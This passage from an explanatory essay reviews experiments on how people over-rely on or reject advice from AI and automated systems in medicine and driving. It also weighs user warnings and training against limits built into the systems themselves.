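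A third group received GPT-4 and a short training session on how to use it, and only about 60% of them got the task right. The training may have made them more willing to rely on the model without helping them recognise a task it couldn't do. The Army's training of Patriot crews seems to have had a similar effect.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models may well solve that task, but experts still accept wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. The researchers didn't tell them that the model's answer or its citations were wrong in some of the cases. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have. Those in the study by Wu and colleagues made the opposite mistake and left out good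 advice. With a better model, people accept wrong advice less often, but ignoring advice does more harm because more of it is correct.

### Telling drivers what a feature cannot do

A feature's name and description can change what drivers expect of it. Singer and Jenness (2020), in a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, introduced 90 people to the same partly automated driving system under one of two invented names. The introduction to "AutonoDrive" emphasized what the system could do, while the introduction to "DriveAssist" emphasized its limits. People in the "AutonoDrive" group were more likely to overestimate the system. Because the name and the emphasis changed together, we can't tell from this experiment how much effect the name would have by itself.

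Correct expectations may still not be enough in an emergency. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), people drove on a test track in a car that steered and kept its distance very reliably. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation would not avoid. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes.

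The researchers concluded that the drivers had seen the object but had not understood they needed to act. The alerts and attention checks in Tesla's 2023 recall should therefore help a driver who is looking at a phone, but they may do little for one who watches a truck cross the road and expects the car to brake.

### Explaining a faulty tool to clinicians

Doctors might be able to catch a program's mistakes if it shows why it reached its conclusions. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by asking 457 American clinicians to judge what was causing patients' breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A fairly accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray it had used.

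The researchers had also built models with deliberate faults, such as one that took old age as a sign of pneumonia. These models reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The explanations often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning sign, but most clinicians did not respond to it.

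This experiment is especially relevant to a change of setting because a model that learned a misleading cue at one hospital would behave much like the faulty models. Doctors at the next hospital might follow the model even if the screen showed them the cue. Similarly, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people rely on a system more without helping them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

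### Warnings about chatbots

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a better warning would help people who ask chatbots about their health. They randomly assigned 500 people to five groups. The control group saw only a generic disclaimer. The other four saw a series of cards describing either general or health-related risks of language models, with or without an explanation of how the models work. These participants had to wait five seconds on each card, then say how important the information was and whether they had already known it. All five groups then saw the same five example conversations and answered questions about their attitudes.

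The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people who saw the cards would have trusted chatbots less than the average person in the control group. Health-related cards reduced trust more than general ones. In the control group, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most. The cards reduced trust most among people with less knowledge, which narrowed this gap.

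The researchers had also predicted that the cards would make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot, but on average this did not happen. After seeing the cards, people who knew more about AI were more confident than similar people in the control group, while those who enjoyed analytical thinking less were less confident. The cards also changed whether people preferred a chatbot or a search engine for medical questions, but people still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship.

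It's hard to say whether the warning failed by not making people more confident, because someone who was wrongly sure when to trust a chatbot should become less sure. The experiment measured attitudes immediately after the warning and did not ask people to judge answers that might be wrong, so it can't show whether those who saw the cards would make better decisions. If a warning lowered trust in good and bad answers equally, people would rely on fewer bad answers but also reject more good ones.

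### Showing how confident the system is

A system could instead vary its warning with each answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this with 404 people in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). Participants answered medical questions with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the search engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with its answers less often and answered more accurately themselves. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

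This is better evidence than a fall in trust alone, because accuracy improved too. The effect also depended on a small change of wording, so a developer would have to test its exact wording. The experiment measured the effect while people were using the tool, but someone who sees the same phrase every day for a year may stop noticing it.

Displayed confidence helps users only if it matches how often the system is right, and it may no longer match in a new setting. Suppose a program's answers marked "90% sure" are correct nine times in ten at the hospital that developed it. If a second hospital has sicker patients, those answers might be correct only six times in ten. Doctors who had learned to rely on the number would make more mistakes than doctors who had never seen it. The second hospital would need to check the number against its own records, just as it would check an alarm threshold.

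### The case for informing and training people

Many researchers conclude that developers and operators should inform people better. Of the experiments above, the one on expressions of uncertainty supports this most directly, because people received the information when they needed it and their answers improved. The rheumatology trial supports training people in medicine instead, because the students knew more medicine than the British public did, but not necessarily more about the model's limits.

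A nurse who knows that chatbots can be wrong about drug doses still has to notice which dose is wrong, and knowing the drug will help her more than a general warning. Young and Stanton, specialists in how people work with machines, accept that rigorous training like that given to pilots may offset some of the harm automation does to performance. Drivers get far less training than pilots, and patients using a chatbot get almost none.

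Informing users is also inexpensive, and a developer can do it for a product already in use. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers on frightening messages in general, which found that such messages were more effective when they also told people how to respond. An instruction to restart a Patriot battery every few hours works because the crew can tell when to act on it. A similar instruction is much harder to write for a chatbot whose errors look like its correct answers.

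### The case for safety that doesn't rest on users' knowledge

Designers usually automate as much of a task as technology allows and leave the rest to a person. In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) propose instead keeping the person in active control until a machine can do the entire task perfectly reliably, then switching directly to full automation. They call this the cliff-edge principle.

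They argue that a system that nearly always works teaches people to rely on it, and that people are bad at watching for rare failures. People also lose practice, so they are least prepared when they have to take over in the hardest cases. Telling them about these problems doesn't restore the practice or make it easier to watch for failures. The track experiment by Victor and colleagues is strong evidence for this view, because drivers crashed even though they had been told about the system's limits and were looking at the road.

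The objection doesn't apply to all partial automation. Young and Stanton accept traction control, for example, because it does something that drivers don't consciously do themselves. For tasks that drivers do think about, Young and Stanton would use the automation's sensors to help the driver instead of replacing part of the driver's job. Engineers developed cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead partly because rear-end collisions make up over a quarter of crashes. The same equipment could show drivers how close they are to that car and how fast they are approaching it. Better brake lights, which require no automation, might also help.

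The main argument against waiting is that more people may die in the meantime. Young and Stanton cite a model in which automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that such estimates may not account for how automation worsens people's driving. The estimate is also a weak defence of systems like Autopilot, which still depend on a driver, unless the car and driver together are safer than the driver alone.

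Perfect reliability is a very strict condition, and Young and Stanton thought full automation of driving was probably several decades away. Waymo's taxis already drive with nobody at the wheel. They are far from perfect, but the company has in effect applied a milder form of the principle to one setting at a time. Passengers don't need to know the car's limits on roads within the domain, and when the cars proved unsafe around freeway roadworks, Waymo took them off freeways without having to retrain anybody.

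Giving people advice and leaving them in control doesn't guarantee safety either. The chatbots in the experiment by Bean and colleagues worked this way, and people did worse with them than with a search engine. The form of the advice may matter more. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with a good symptom-assessment app, built specifically to help people decide what care they need. People's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with the app but barely changed with the language model, going from 54.8% to 54.2%.

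One likely reason is that such an app asks the questions, so users don't have to know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study showing how much doctors learn by asking. Doctors had already reached the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history.

Developers can build the same habit into a chatbot. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) designed one that asks for missing details before it answers. In a randomised test, participants rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot, without knowing which version they were using. These ratings are opinions, and people can like a conversation that ends in wrong advice, but the design addresses a failure that appeared repeatedly in the British conversations.

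Limits built into a system can also be wrong. A program that rejects every patient its label doesn't cover may turn away someone it could have helped, and a car that refuses to steer itself on unsuitable roads needs an accurate map. Building in the limits means that a few engineers, rather than thousands of users, have to know them well. The engineers can test whether the limits are right, but any error they make affects everyone who uses the system.

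The evidence favours building limits into a system for dangers that it can detect and users cannot, such as a road with cross traffic or a photograph from the wrong camera. Training users makes more sense when they have information that the system lacks, as a nurse does when a patient mentions being pregnant. Operators of most products will need both, but a warning is a poor substitute where the developer could have built in a limit.

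### What experiments on users can and cannot show

The main strength of these studies is random assignment. Hospitals that train their staff might have fewer errors simply because they are better run, and random assignment largely removes that explanation. An experiment can also isolate one feature of a product. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial in which patients in all three groups used the same screens in the same app, and only the model's hidden instructions differed. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from those instructions, not the layout.

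However, most participants were not in real danger. The people in the British experiment read about a headache but didn't have one. A frightened patient might describe the pain more fully, or might be too distressed to type much. Participants recruited online may also put in less effort than people deciding about their own health. The control group faced the same artificial conditions, so the comparison between groups is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

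Experiments are also short, so they may underestimate overreliance. A driver who has used a feature for 30 minutes has had much less opportunity to become complacent than one who has used it for a year. Researchers also have to plant more errors than people would normally see. If a model made a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases, the 736 decisions in the dermatology experiment would be expected to include fewer than one. But people who see several errors in an hour may become more careful than they would be at work.

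Almost no experiment is large enough to measure rare harms. Researchers need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct answers from 45% to 35%. They would need more than 23,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise in dangerous mistakes from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. A developer can therefore use an experiment to find out whether people understand a chatbot's advice, but will need records from actual use to learn how often people are seriously harmed.
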